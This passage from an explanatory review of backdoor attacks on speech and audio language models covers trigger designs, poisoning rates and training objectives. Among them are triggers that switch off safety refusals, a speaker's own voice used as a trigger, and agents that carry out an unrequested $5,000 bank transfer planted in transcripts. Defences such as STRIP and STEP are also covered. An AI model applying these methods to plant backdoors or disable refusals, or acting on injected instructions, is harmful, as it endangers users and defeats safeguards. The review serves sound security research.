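They then tested the best case for an attacker. They picked the 20 most similar pairs from 1,211 enrolled speakers and 5,994 training speakers, with similarity scores from 0.75 to 0.98, and trained a new model with the matching targets. Several triggers now passed for the victim more than 90% of the time, though others failed despite a high similarity score. The equal error rate rose only from 2.4% to about 2.6%. Such close pairs are rare, and for most enrolled speakers the nearest match scored between 0.5 and 0.7. An attacker would also need a recording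 of the victim to find a close pair, and could more easily use that recording to clone the victim's voice.

The clicks, like Zhai and colleagues' tones, were added to the recordings digitally. The verification results also explain why grouping may fail on a large collection. A tone near a group's centre passes only for people whose voices are close to that centre, and a more accurate model accepts a narrower range of voices for each customer.

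### A trigger made of delays

Tones, clicks and synthetic voices are all sounds that an attacker adds. *GDBack* instead changes when parts of the speech arrive. The attacker passes a recording through an all-pass filter, which keeps the strength of every frequency the same but delays some frequencies more than others. For one filter centred on frequency ω₀, the delay is approximately

τ(ω) = (1 − r²) / (1 − 2r·cos(ω − ω₀) + r²)

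measurements of the waveform, where r sets how sharply the delay concentrates around the centre. With r = 0.9 this is 19 measurements at the centre. The researchers applied ten such filters in a row to speech with 16,000 measurements a second, which delays sound at 4,000 hertz by about 12 milliseconds. At 3,500 hertz the delay is under 3 milliseconds, and at low frequencies it is a small fraction of one.

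They tested only identification, on 251 speakers from each of two collections, and relabelled 5% of the training clips with the target's name. Across three models, the attack succeeded 95% to 99.7% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary speech stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the clean models' accuracy.

A further experiment confirmed that the delays were responsible. When the researchers kept the filter's effect on timing and removed its slight effect on strength, one model classified 99.8% of clips as the target. When they did the reverse, the figure was 0.3%, about the same as for untouched speech. The model had also learned the frequency of the delay quite precisely. Moving the delay's centre from 4,000 to 3,500 hertz reduced the attack's success rate from 98.7% to 0.9%.

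The altered speech is hard to spot on a spectrogram, which shows energy but not this kind of timing. Transcription software made errors in 6.7% of words, compared with 6.5% before filtering. The researchers rated the sound quality with software and ran no listening test, so we don't know whether people can hear the change.

The trigger usually still worked when played through a loudspeaker. In an ordinary room, with a phone playing the clips to a computer a metre away, the three models classified 96.5%, 99% and 78% of the clips as the target. The researchers used only recordings, but an attacker could probably also apply the filter to live speech, since it doesn't depend on later audio.

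None of this solves the enrolment problem, because the target was in the training data. Since models can learn the centre frequency so precisely, an attacker might give each group of similar voices its own delay, as Zhai and colleagues gave each group a tone, but *GDBack* doesn't test this.

### A watermark for a speech collection

The owner of a speech collection can use a backdoor as evidence that a system was trained on it. Licences often forbid commercial training on public recordings, but a company that breaks the licence doesn't have to disclose its data. Li and colleagues therefore used the 20 tones as a watermark. The owner adds them to the collection before publishing it and later checks whether a suspect system accepts them.

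A few accepted tones would prove nothing, because any system occasionally accepts the wrong sound. In each trial the owner enrols a person, plays the 20 tones, and then plays recordings of 20 strangers. This is the comparison missing from the original attack. If the system reveals only whether it accepted each sound, the owner sets aside trials in which both sets or neither set got in. Suppose n trials remain, and in b of them only a tone got in. If the tones had no advantage over the strangers, each remaining trial would be a coin toss, and the chance of at least b such results would be

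p = 2⁻ⁿ · Σ C(n, k), summed over k from b to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. If no stranger ever gets in, five successes are enough to reach the usual 5% standard, since 2⁻⁵ is about 3%. The watermark therefore doesn't have to work every time.

Li and colleagues tested three models on 500 speakers from TIMIT and 500 from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. They trained the models on 90% of the speakers and added the tones to 15% of the clips.

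| Data and model | Equal error rate, clean | Equal error rate, watermarked | A tone accepted, one person enrolled | A tone accepted, five enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, LSTM | 4.6% | 6.4% | 81% | 100% |
| TIMIT, ECAPA | 2.8% | 5.5% | 59% | 100% |
| TIMIT, CAM++ | 4.3% | 7.1% | 55% | 98% |
| LibriSpeech, LSTM | 6.3% | 8.3% | 97% | 100% |
| LibriSpeech, ECAPA | 4.1% | 6.9% | 77% | 100% |
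| LibriSpeech, CAM++ | 6.7% | 7.2% | 58% | 100% |

With 60 trials per audit, a closely related standard test identified every model trained on the watermarked data, with p-values of about 0.0001 or lower. Clean models, and watermarked models tested with the wrong tones, had p-values of at least 0.89, so there were no false positives. The results were equally clear when the system also returned its similarity scores.

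The watermark also survived several attempts to remove it. Enough of it remained for the audit after pruning (deleting parts of the network) and after further training on clean clips. The most damaging treatment, a small random change to the volume of the training clips, cut the success rate on CAM++ to 21%, which is still about 12 trials out of 60.

Researchers who use the collection as its licence allows would get a noticeably worse model. Li and colleagues describe the rise in error rates as moderate, at no more than about three percentage points, but the rate for ECAPA on TIMIT nearly doubled.

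A thief could also clean the data before training on it. Guo and colleagues used a standard method that groups clips by the model's internal response to them, and it found every clip containing the tones from the original attack. Li and colleagues didn't include this kind of search in their removal tests. They also used small collections, and Fortier and colleagues' failure on nearly 6,000 speakers raises doubts about whether the watermark would work in a modern training set, which is much larger.

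The audit also requires the target's cooperation, because sixty trials with 20 tones and 20 strangers make 2,400 attempts, and a service with a sensible limit on failures would interrupt them. The watermark is also a working backdoor in every model trained on the collection, including models from developers who had permission to use it. Anyone who learned the tones could try them on those developers' customers.

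## Planted triggers in large speech models and voice agents

A backdoor in a word recogniser or voice check like those in the last two sections can do little more than make it report "stop" or accept a caller. Larger speech models write sentences, answer questions and operate other software, so an attacker who plants a trigger in one can choose from far more behaviours.

### A transcript or the sound itself

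Developers connect speech to a large language model in two main ways. In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser transcribes the recording and passes only the text to the language model. In an end-to-end system, an audio language model processes the recording itself. Typically, an encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, and a connector converts these into a form the language model can use. The language model then generates a reply from this input and any written request.

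The cascade remains common because a developer can attach almost any text model to almost any recogniser. But the transcript omits much of what was in the recording. "Open the door" is transcribed the same way whether a child whispered it or a stranger shouted it over a siren. A backdoor in the cascade's language model can therefore respond only to words, not to a sound such as a whistle. A backdoor in the recogniser can respond to any sound, but it can act only by changing the transcript.

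| Where the backdoor is | What can set it off | What it changes directly |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser in a cascade | Any sound, including a particular voice | The transcript |
| Language model in a cascade | Words | The reply and the use of tools |
| Audio language model | Any sound, or words | The reply and the use of tools |

An investigator can compare a cascade's transcript with the recording to find words that nobody said. An audio language model may answer without ever writing a transcript, which leaves less to check. AudioHijack gets similar outputs from untampered models, but the attacker has to run a computer search to find how to alter each recording, whereas a planted trigger can be as simple as a faster voice.

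### Noise that switches off refusals

Companies train their models to refuse requests for help with fraud, hacking or violence. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, planted triggers that cancel those refusals in three audio language models: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o. They built AudioSafe, a collection of 2,000 harmful requests, and trained each model to refuse the recordings without a trigger. In 5% of the training recordings (at most 100), they added a trigger and replaced the refusal with a compliant reply. They also added 1,000 harmless conversations to keep the models useful.

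The poisoned examples mainly teach the model when to start complying with harmful requests, because it has already learned much of what it needs to answer them from its earlier training. This is probably why so few examples were enough, and why the triggers also worked on requests from three other collections.

The researchers tried five triggers. The table gives averages over the three models, and the columns for other collections also average over the three collections.

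| Trigger | Harmful replies with trigger, AudioSafe | Harmful replies with trigger, other collections | Refusals without trigger, AudioSafe | Refusals without trigger, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed speech rate | 100% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Emotion | 100% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| Background noise | 89% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Accent | 51% | 38% | 99% | 63% |
| Volume | 5% | 4% | 90% | 75% |

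Across all four collections, attacks triggered by speech rate succeeded 99.5% of the time on average, and those triggered by noise succeeded 93.5% of the time. Attacks triggered by emotion succeeded more than 90% of the time even when the researchers poisoned only 3% of the training data.

Volume hardly worked at all. Lin and colleagues conclude that the encoders are less sensitive to it, and a little arithmetic suggests why. Turning a recording up multiplies the whole waveform by a number α, so the energy E at every frequency becomes α²E. Speech models usually work with the logarithm of the energy, which becomes

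log E + 2 log α.

A change in volume adds the same constant everywhere. Speech software often adjusts recordings to a standard level, which removes the constant before the model can learn from it. A change in pace alters the pattern itself, so levelling the volume doesn't remove it.

The volume experiment also damaged the models, which refused only 75% of unaltered requests from the other collections. They may have learned to comply sometimes without learning when. The models in the accent experiment similarly failed to refuse about 37% of unaltered requests from those collections. They gave harmful replies to 38% of the accented ones, so the accent made almost no difference there. The accent worked on AudioSafe, but much better on MiniCPM-o (78%) than on the two Qwen models (34% and 41%).

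It matters little in this attack whether a listener would notice the trigger, because the person who wants the harmful answer also supplies the recording and can speed it up with ordinary editing software. Other users may set off the backdoor by accident, as with the rain trigger in word recognisers, because the noises Lin and colleagues suggest include vehicles and snatches of conversation. Their emotion trigger is harder to interpret, because they describe it as a signal added to the recording and don't show that a person who was actually angry would set it off.

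### How far a click travels

Developers usually build an audio language model by taking an encoder from one source and a language model from another and training a connector between them, so an attacker may control only one of the parts. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) tested each part separately. Their trigger was a 0.22-second typewriter click, as loud as the speech. Some of the team had earlier tied clicks to particular people in speaker recognition.

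The model joined the encoder WavLM Large to TinyLlama, a small language model with 1.1 billion parameters. It could transcribe a recording and estimate the speaker's gender, age and emotion. In one attack, the click made the model report that the speaker was angry, and in another, it made the model transcribe any recording as "This is a malicious sentence."

The emotion attack needed one click, but the transcription attack needed one every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. A click affects the encoder's output only for nearby sound, whereas a false transcript has to replace words throughout the recording. Repeating the click in the emotion attack lowered its success rate by about ten percentage points.

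| Parts that the attacker poisoned | Transcription attack | Emotion attack |
|---|---|---|
| All three, trained together | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Encoder only, the others clean and fixed | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Connector only, the others clean and fixed | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Language model only, the others clean and fixed | 0% | 57.1% |
| Encoder, reused while the others train on clean data | 0% | 63.5% |
| Connector, reused while the others train on clean data | 0% | 19.1% |
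| Language model, reused while the others train on clean data | 0% | 17.2% |

The encoder was the best place to plant the trigger, but keeping it clean gave little protection. When the researchers held a clean encoder fixed and poisoned the other two parts, both attacks still succeeded 91% of the time. A clean encoder evidently passes on enough information about the click for later parts to detect it.

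The last three rows cover cases where a developer downloads one poisoned part and trains the rest on clean data. The transcription attack failed completely. In emotion recognition, only the encoder passed on the backdoor. The 19.1% and 17.2% in the last two rows are about what guessing among six emotions would give.

The researchers compared the model's internal representations of each clip with and without clicks to find where the transcription attack failed. The average cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.62 at the output of the poisoned encoder. It rose to almost 1 after the connector, which was trained without poisoning, so the connector had removed nearly all of the difference. In the emotion attack, the similarity rose only to 0.93, so part of the trigger's effect remained.

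Fortier and colleagues suggest that ambiguity explains the difference. Clean training clearly contradicts a false transcript, but the same voice could plausibly be angry or afraid, and the model labeled emotions correctly only about 60% of the time even without an attack. This fits their finding that attacks on gender and age also failed when they reused the encoder, but it remains a hypothesis based on one small model. The emotion recordings came from 91 actors repeating the same 12 sentences, so the 63.5% figure may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

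### One siren, nine tasks

An attacker who publishes an encoder usually can't know what other people will build with it, and a false label such as "angry" means nothing to a translation system. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, therefore designed a backdoor that makes an encoder's output nearly useless for any task whenever a siren sounds in the background, rather than one that controls the final output.

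They started from HuBERT and WavLM, two published encoders that developers adapt to many tasks, and trained them further to

minimise κ · (1 − cos(o, v)) + (loss on clean speech).

Here o is the encoder's output for a clip with the siren, v is a fixed list of ones, and κ sets the balance between the two goals. The first term pushes the output for every clip with a siren towards the same direction, regardless of the words or the speaker. Software added later can't recover information that the encoder has discarded. The second term keeps the encoder working on ordinary speech.

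That second term is hard to compute because the encoders' makers often don't publish the groups of similar sounds used in training. The encoders learned by guessing which of these groups a hidden piece of speech belonged to. The attackers made substitute groups by using k-means to sort the encoder's own outputs for about 115 hours of speech that weren't part of the original training.

They also had to choose which layer of the encoder to attack, because many products combine the outputs of all the layers. When they attacked the last layer, the siren left the earlier ones usable, and a speaker-identification system built on HuBERT was still right 74% of the time. Accuracy fell to 0.7% when they attacked the fourth of the twelve main layers, which also disrupted all the later ones.

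The table shows the results with HuBERT. The siren in these files had a tenth of the power of the speech.

| Task and measure | Clean encoder, siren | Poisoned encoder, no siren | Poisoned encoder, siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, word errors | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Speech sounds, errors | 8.2% | 5.4% | 99.8% |
| Keywords, accuracy | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
| Intent of a command, accuracy | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
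| Translation into German, BLEU score | 14.2 | 15.9 | 0.9 |
| Emotion, accuracy | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |
| Speaker identification, accuracy | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| Speaker verification, equal error rate | 6.1% | 5.5% | 31.3% |
| Who spoke when, error rate | 6.8% | 6.6% | 25.3% |

The first column matters because a siren can ruin a recording without any backdoor. At this volume, the siren did little harm to the clean encoder. WavLM showed the same pattern.

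Yun and colleagues say that the poisoned encoder works as well as the original on ordinary speech. This is true of most tasks, but speaker identification accuracy without the siren fell from 81.9% to 76.9%. A developer who compared the download with published results for the original might notice the drop.

The backdoor survived the usual process of adapting an encoder to a task. In the transcription test, the siren still caused errors in nearly every word after the developer's 25,000 training updates on ten hours of clean, labelled speech. Much longer training on far more speech weakened it. The result probably differs from that of Fortier's transcription attack because the two triggers do different things. Her team's click carried a specific message, which the later parts could learn to ignore while the original words were still present in the encoder's output. The siren removes the words,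 so training the later parts cannot recover them.

For the over-the-air test, the researchers played 204 recordings from a tablet one metre from a laptop's microphone. The recogniser built on the poisoned encoder made errors in 16.6% of words without the siren, 80.7% with the siren from the same loudspeaker, and 82.7% with the siren from a second loudspeaker on the opposite side of the microphone. The attacker therefore doesn't need access to the recording or careful timing. But the researchers set the one-second siren to sound about as loud as the speech, and at that level it also raised the clean encoder's errors from 15.3% to about 25%. The backdoor accounts for most of the damage, though the siren itself did more harm in the room than in the files.

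A real siren might also set off the backdoor before the attacker wants it to. The tests used the same sound to plant and activate the backdoor, so they don't show how similar a passing ambulance's siren would have to be to activate it. The researchers also tried a beep followed by a bark, which is less likely to occur by chance.

| Sound added to the speech | Word errors, poisoned encoder | Word errors, clean encoder |
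|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Beep | 11.9% | 13.0% |
| Bark | 14.9% | 18.6% |
| Bark, then beep | 12.5% | 13.8% |
| Beep, then bark | 81.9% | 14.2% |

The two noises had to come in the right order, which makes the trigger similar to a two-note tune. An encoder that can learn this sequence could presumably learn a short melody or a spoken phrase, although none of these four papers tested either.

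The attacker in this case can stop a product from working but can't choose what it does instead. This would be a nuisance in a device that transcribes meetings, but it could be more serious in a safety system that has to recognise shouts for help, since these often occur together with sirens.

### When the victim's voice is the trigger

Every trigger described so far requires someone or something to make a particular sound at the right moment. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues removed that requirement in *You Are the Trigger* (2026) by using the victim's natural voice as the trigger. The model transcribes everyone else normally but misbehaves when one chosen person speaks, whatever they say. The attacker needs no phrase or loudspeaker and doesn't have to know when or where the victim will use the system.

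Cai and colleagues had already made one person's voice a trigger in small word recognisers, but they tested it with recordings that software had converted into that voice. Krčo's team tested their trigger with real recordings of the victim, from sessions that were not in the model's training data.

A recogniser is trained to transcribe words the same way whoever says them, which can push it to ignore who is talking. But Whisper, OpenAI's published recogniser, retains enough information about the speaker that a simple classifier using its encoder's output could distinguish the target from other people with about 98% accuracy. The first phase of the attack makes that information more prominent, and the second connects it to the attacker's output.

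In the first phase, the attacker trains the recogniser on audiobook recordings of 251 people while also making it identify the reader. The combined loss is

L = L(transcription) + λ · L(speaker),

with λ = 0.3. A small temporary classifier produces the speaker's name from the encoder's average output, and the attacker deletes it afterwards. For audio language models, the attacker instead trains the model to write a label for each speaker.

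In the second phase, the attacker pairs recordings of the victim with a false transcript and mixes them with correctly transcribed speech from other people. Two minutes of the victim's real speech were enough when the researchers added 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program. Without the cloned speech, the success rate fell from 90.2% to 72.6%. Increasing the real speech to six minutes barely helped.

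The main target was the actor Judi Dench, and the false transcript was always "I am hacked". Whisper-medium produced it for 90.2% of her unseen clips, and Parakeet, Nvidia's recogniser, for 97.0%. The Whisper figure averages three training runs with a standard deviation of 14.3 points, which implies that two runs reached about 97% or more and the third about 74%. For other speakers from the same collection, the false positive rate was 1.7% on Whisper and zero on Parakeet. With 80 test clips per run, 1.7% is consistent with four false alarms in one run and none in the other two.

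Her voice turned out to be an easy one for Whisper-medium. The table gives the success rates for all five people the researchers tried.

| Target | Whisper-medium | Whisper-large | Parakeet | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judi Dench | 90.2% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 92.4% |
| Dev Patel | 49.9% | 96.0% | 80.8% | 8.5% |
| Michael Sheen | 67.7% | 91.7% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Naomi Watts | 53.2% | 70.7% | 74.1% | 43.1% |
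| Ryan Gosling | 61.5% | 88.7% | 54.6% | 26.8% |

On Whisper-medium, the four other speakers had rates of 49.9% to 67.7%. The attack was stronger on larger Whisper models, averaging 26% over these four speakers on the small version and 87% on the large one. Audio language models were much more resistant, with four of them, including Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral Mini, averaging between 18% and 32%. This is a little surprising, since those models are supposed to keep information about the speaker all the way through. Krčo and colleagues suspect that the written prompt dilutes the trigger, but they offer this to explain the audio models' false alarms, not these low rates.

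The Qwen models had serious false alarms. When Dench was the target, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B wrote "I am hacked" for 19% of clips from FLEURS, a collection of ordinary speech, and the smaller version did so for 26%. A company would discover that within minutes. Whisper-medium never wrote the phrase on FLEURS, but its word error rate there nearly doubled, from 6.7% to 13.2%. Parakeet was the most promising model for an attacker, because its error rate rose by at most 1.6 percentage points on any of three test collections.

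People who sound like the victim can also set off the trigger. Whisper-medium misfired on 10.9% of clips from the 16 voices in the collection most similar to Naomi Watts's, but there were almost no such errors for Michael Sheen. Similarity scores didn't predict well which people would be affected.

Background noise lowered Dench's success rate on Whisper-medium from 90.2% to 81.4%, and moderate echo lowered it to 83.5%. Limiting the sound to the telephone band lowered it to an average of 53.2% over three runs. The standard deviation was 49 points, so one run must have been close to zero, one around 60% and one close to 100%. An attacker who trained a single model for use on telephone calls therefore couldn't know whether the attack would work without first testing it on telephone-quality speech.

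The researchers also tried a subtler change than a fixed sentence. They trained Whisper-medium to insert or remove "not" when transcribing Dench, which reverses the meaning and leaves the rest of the transcript looking normal. This worked in 35% of the clips where such a change was possible, but in only 12.6% when they skipped the first phase. For the fixed sentence, skipping that phase barely changed the success rate but caused more transcription errors. The "not" attack was also easier to notice, because the word error rate on FLEURS rose to 19.7%.

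### A bank transfer that nobody asked for

A false transcript becomes more dangerous when a language model acts on it. In their last attack, Krčo and colleagues trained the speech model to transcribe Dench's words and then add an instruction to transfer $5,000. They passed the transcript to an unmodified AI agent in a simulated bank and checked whether it made the transfer.

Whisper-medium inserted the instruction into 93.2% of her transcripts and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B into 77.4%. The false positive rates for other speakers were 1.7% and 3.3%. Four agents then received up to 32 of the altered transcripts from each training run.

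| Agent | Made the transfer, Whisper transcripts | Made the transfer, Qwen transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |

The paper's abstract reports harmful actions in "up to 87.5%" of cases, but the highest figure in its results is 94.8%. The abstract also reports that the instruction appears in 96.9% of the target's transcripts, while the figures in the results are 93.2% and 77.4%. The detailed results are the better guide because they include the number of clips and the variation between runs.

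The percentages in the table leave out transcripts in which the instruction did not appear. Multiplying them by the share of transcripts in which it did appear gives an estimate of how often Dench's speech would lead to a transfer. The result is about 77% for Whisper and Claude Opus (0.932 × 0.823) and about 73% for Qwen and GPT-4o (0.774 × 0.948). For Claude Haiku it is about 45% with Whisper and 38% with Qwen. An attacker might be content with any of these rates, because a person speaks to an assistant many times and one transfer is enough.

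GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer agents may behave differently, but it is hard to say what an agent should have done with these transcripts. In the calendar attack on Gemini, the planted instruction came from an outside document, so a developer could at least try to make the assistant treat such text as untrusted. Here it was part of the user's own message, where legitimate instructions also appear. An agent could refuse large transfers unrelated to the rest of the request, which may explain some of the refusals in the table, but it would also refuse some genuine customers who changed the subject.

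Checking the speaker's voice would not help, because the right person is speaking. A spoken confirmation may not help either, because it would pass through the same recogniser, which an attacker could train to transcribe the victim's answer as "yes", although the researchers did not test this. Requiring the user to tap a screen that shows the amount would avoid the problem. So would showing users the transcript before the agent acts on it, if they read it.

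The two-phase method requires the attacker to control the fine-tuning, as a dishonest supplier or an insider might. Tampering with a few clips in a public collection isn't enough. For Whisper, the attack also depends on the victim's company using the model as delivered, because further training on clean speech removed the backdoor in the researchers' tests.

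## Finding and removing planted triggers

A developer who trained a speech model can search its training data for poisoned clips. Someone who downloaded the model usually has only the weights, and a customer who rents it can only submit audio and see the output. Each kind of access allows different defences. Researchers developed many of these defences for images, and some work badly on sound.

### Searching the training data

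Activation clustering looks for the separation that Cai and colleagues saw inside poisoned word recognisers, where clips with the trigger formed a group of their own. The developer takes these steps:

1. Train the model on the suspect data, including any poison.
2. Run every training clip through the model and record its internal values just before the final decision.
3. Take all the clips with one label, such as "stop", and split them into two groups with k-means.
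4. Do the same for every other label, and look for one whose clips fall into two clearly separate groups.
5. Listen to the smaller group or delete it, then train a new model from scratch.

Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind the method in *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models*. A poisoned clip activates the parts of the model that respond to its real class as well as those that respond to its false label, so it looks different from a genuine example.

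Poisoned clips are also easier to spot within one label than in the whole dataset. Xin and colleagues poisoned only 5% of their training data, but all the poisoned clips had the same label. If the ten words were equally common, about a third of the clips with that label contained the trigger.

Deleting the smaller group could remove the clean clips if the attacker leaves the labels correct. Lan and colleagues poisoned 70% of the clips of their target word, so the smaller group would be the clean one. The method also requires a short list of labels, which a transcription model doesn't have. A developer who finds poisoned clips also has to pay to retrain the model.

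### Inspecting the weights

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model and some clean examples. In a clean word recogniser, it takes a large change to make every clip come out as "stop". In a backdoored one, a short whistle may be enough. The defender therefore looks for the smallest change that produces each label. The original method changes part of an image. For a sound δ added to speech, the equivalent search for label y would be

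minimise over δ: Σ L(f(x + δ), y) + λ · size(δ), summed over clean clips x.

This is close to the search for adversarial audio, except that one sound has to work on every clip. The defender repeats it for each label and checks whether one of the sounds is unusually small:

index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD).

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the sizes from their own median, and an index above 2 is suspicious. In an invented example, nine words need sounds of sizes 47 through 55, one at each whole number, and a tenth word, "stop", needs a sound of size 12. The median is 50.5 and the MAD is 2.5, so the index for "stop" is 38.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5), or about 10. The defender can then add the reconstructed sound to clean clips, keep their correct labels and train the model on them so that it learns to ignore the sound.

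No single added sound can reproduce a raised pitch or a changed rhythm, so this version of the search would probably miss those triggers. The search also needs a target label. Yun and colleagues rejected defences made for large image and text models because those defences need one too, and their siren attack has no target label.

Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without reconstructing its trigger. The defender runs clean speech through the model, deletes the neurons that respond least, and then retrains the pruned model on clean data. Neurons that respond only to a siren should be nearly inactive during ordinary speech, so they should be among the first deleted. Yun and colleagues tested fine-pruning on a transcription system built on their poisoned encoder.

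| Neurons removed | Word errors without siren | Word errors with siren |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 13.9% | 97.2% |
| 40% | 17.9% | 85.6% |
| 60% | 23.4% | 37.3% |

Removing 60% of the neurons doubled the errors on ordinary speech, and the siren could still trigger the backdoor, which apparently shares many of its neurons with speech recognition.

### Mixing in other speech

A defender who can only query the model can still test a recording for a trigger. STRIP, which Gao and colleagues published in 2019, mixes the suspect recording with several randomly chosen clean ones. Overlapping speech should normally make the model's answers less certain. But if the recording contains a whistle planted to trigger the answer "stop", the model keeps giving that answer with high confidence whatever speech the defender mixes in.

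STRIP measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th answer. A ten-word recogniser that gives every word 10% has an entropy of 3.3 bits. If it gives "stop" 99% and divides the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.1 bits. The defender averages H over the mixtures and raises an alarm if the result is unusually low.

This requires the probabilities, which many services don't reveal. It also assumes that the trigger survives the mixing. A whistle usually does, but the echoes of a particular room may not.

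### STEP

*STEP* (March 2026) describes a detector that uses only the model's final answers and covers both kinds of trigger. It makes 26 altered copies of each recording and checks whether the answer changes.

Fifteen of the copies are mixtures like STRIP's:

mixture = α · x + (1 − α) · z,

where x is the suspect recording and z is a random clean one. The detector uses three values of α with five clean recordings each, and notes how often the answer changes at each value. An answer that survives when the speech has been largely drowned out is suspicious.

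The detector makes the other 11 copies by adding noise or echo, removing echo, cutting high frequencies, resampling the sound or changing its speed. The speech stays intelligible, so a good model should still recognise the speaker or the word. But many triggers depend on a precise acoustic pattern, so a small distortion can break them and return the model to its correct answer. For these copies, the detector therefore treats a changed answer as suspicious.

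The defender needs a set of clean recordings but no examples of an attack. From the clean recordings, one statistical model learns how often answers normally change after mixing, and another learns what normally happens after distortion. Each then gives a new recording a score for how unusual it is. The detector rescales the two scores to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

s = (1 − β) · s(distortion) + β · s(mixing),

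β = (1/σ²(mixing)) / (1/σ²(distortion) + 1/σ²(mixing)).

Each σ² is the variance of that score on clean speech, so the score that varies less gets more weight. If the variances were 0.01 for mixing and 0.03 for distortion, β would be 0.75. The detector raises an alarm when s exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets based on false alarms on clean recordings.

The main test used seven triggers on a model that identified 251 speakers, and they succeeded 95.8% to 100% of the time. One of the triggers, EmoBack, changes the emotion in a voice, and another, TrojanRoom, adds the echoes of a particular room. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a random recording with the trigger scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%.

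| Trigger | STRIP, AUROC | STEP, AUROC | STEP, equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audible tone | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.51% |
| "Ultrasonic" tone | 99.97% | 100% | 0.06% |
| Environmental sound | 100% | 99.85% | 0.31% |
| Raised pitch and masked note | 91.61% | 97.34% | 8.47% |
| Guitar effects (JingleBack) | 88.42% | 94.96% | 8.13% |
| Emotion (EmoBack) | 76.56% | 97.65% | 6.78% |
| Room echo (TrojanRoom) | 76.23% | 95.67% | 7.53% |
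| Average | 90.39% | 97.92% | 4.54% |

STEP's advantage comes from the last four triggers, which change the speech instead of only adding a sound to it. STEP does worst on JingleBack when measured by AUROC, and on the raised pitch when measured by equal error rate. The ultrasonic result is hard to interpret because recordings in the speech collection have 16,000 samples per second, which can't represent frequencies above 8,000 hertz, so the model may have learned a lower tone.

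The mixing test alone had an AUROC of 99.84% for the audible tone but only 58.13% for the room echo. The distortion test alone had AUROCs of 89.52% and 94.04%, respectively. Combining the tests raised the equal error rate for the room echo from 6.56% to 7.53%, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to accept that increase.

Three other detectors did much worse, including SCALE-UP and NEO. SCALE-UP turns up the volume of a recording and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. It scored 50% because the models levelled the volume of each recording before analysing it. NEO also scored about 50%, because it masks only a tenth of a second at a time and can't remove an effect that runs through the whole recording.

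TeCo, which examines how answers change under various distortions, had an average AUROC of 22.82%, well below chance. It scored 4.77% on the room echo, so reversing every verdict would have given 95.23%, almost as good as STEP's score. But a defender wouldn't know to reverse the verdicts without examples of the attack, and doing so would have lowered TeCo's one good result, on the supposedly ultrasonic tone, from 85.36% to 14.64%.

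STEP also worked on other models, though not equally well. Its average equal error rate was 3.59% on a second speaker-identification model, 4.4% on one word recogniser, and 10.6% and 11.7% on two others. On a speaker-verification system that the researchers had poisoned with Zhai and colleagues' tones, the rate was 1.2%.

The over-the-air test used recordings with three of the triggers, played in a meeting room and captured on three phones. The trigger worked in about 175 of 180 recordings, and STEP detected all of those. Every recording contained a trigger, so the test doesn't measure false alarms in a real room, where echo and noise might also make ordinary speech look unusual.

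The attacks in the main tests poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than most of the attacks on word recognisers in earlier sections. A trigger learned from fewer examples might behave differently. The researchers did not test an attacker who knows about STEP. They argue that such an attacker would face conflicting demands, because a trigger strong enough to survive distortion will probably survive mixing too.

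A trigger that is a person's natural voice may avoid that conflict. Noise and moderate echo only slightly weakened the Judi Dench trigger, so distortion would often leave the false answer in place. Mixing her voice with someone else's might well disrupt that answer, as happens with ordinary speech. Nobody has tested STEP on this attack. STEP would first need a way to compare whole transcripts that allows for the small differences normally found between them.

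### One real alarm in 480

Even with an equal error rate of 4.54%, most of STEP's alarms can be false, because most recordings contain no trigger. Suppose one recording in 10,000 has a trigger, and STEP runs at the threshold where its miss rate and false-alarm rate are both 4.54%. Among a million recordings, it catches about 95 of the 100 with a trigger and raises 999,900 × 0.0454 ≈ 45,400 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 480 is real.

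Even at the 0.06% error rate for the easiest trigger, only about one in seven alarms would be real. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half the alarms to be real.

The detector could still be useful if an alarm caused only a minor inconvenience, such as asking the user to tap a screen. Blocking 45,400 ordinary requests would be much harder to justify.

A defender could also count the alarms for each speaker to investigate the model itself instead of individual recordings. If the false alarms were spread evenly over 251 speakers, each speaker would have about 180. An attacker who always impersonated the same person would add 95 to that person's count, about seven times the normal random variation. In practice, false alarms would cluster on some voices, so the defender would need to know each speaker's usual count. This method would miss an attacker who used the trigger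 only once, because one extra alarm would not stand out.

### Removing the sound or the voice

Voice-activity detection, which removes the parts of a recording that contain no speech, is among the least demanding defences that researchers have tried on larger models. Krčo and colleagues report that Bartolini and colleagues (2024) used it against a poisoned version of Whisper, in which environmental sounds triggered false transcripts of various lengths. It mitigated the attack because the triggers were not speech.

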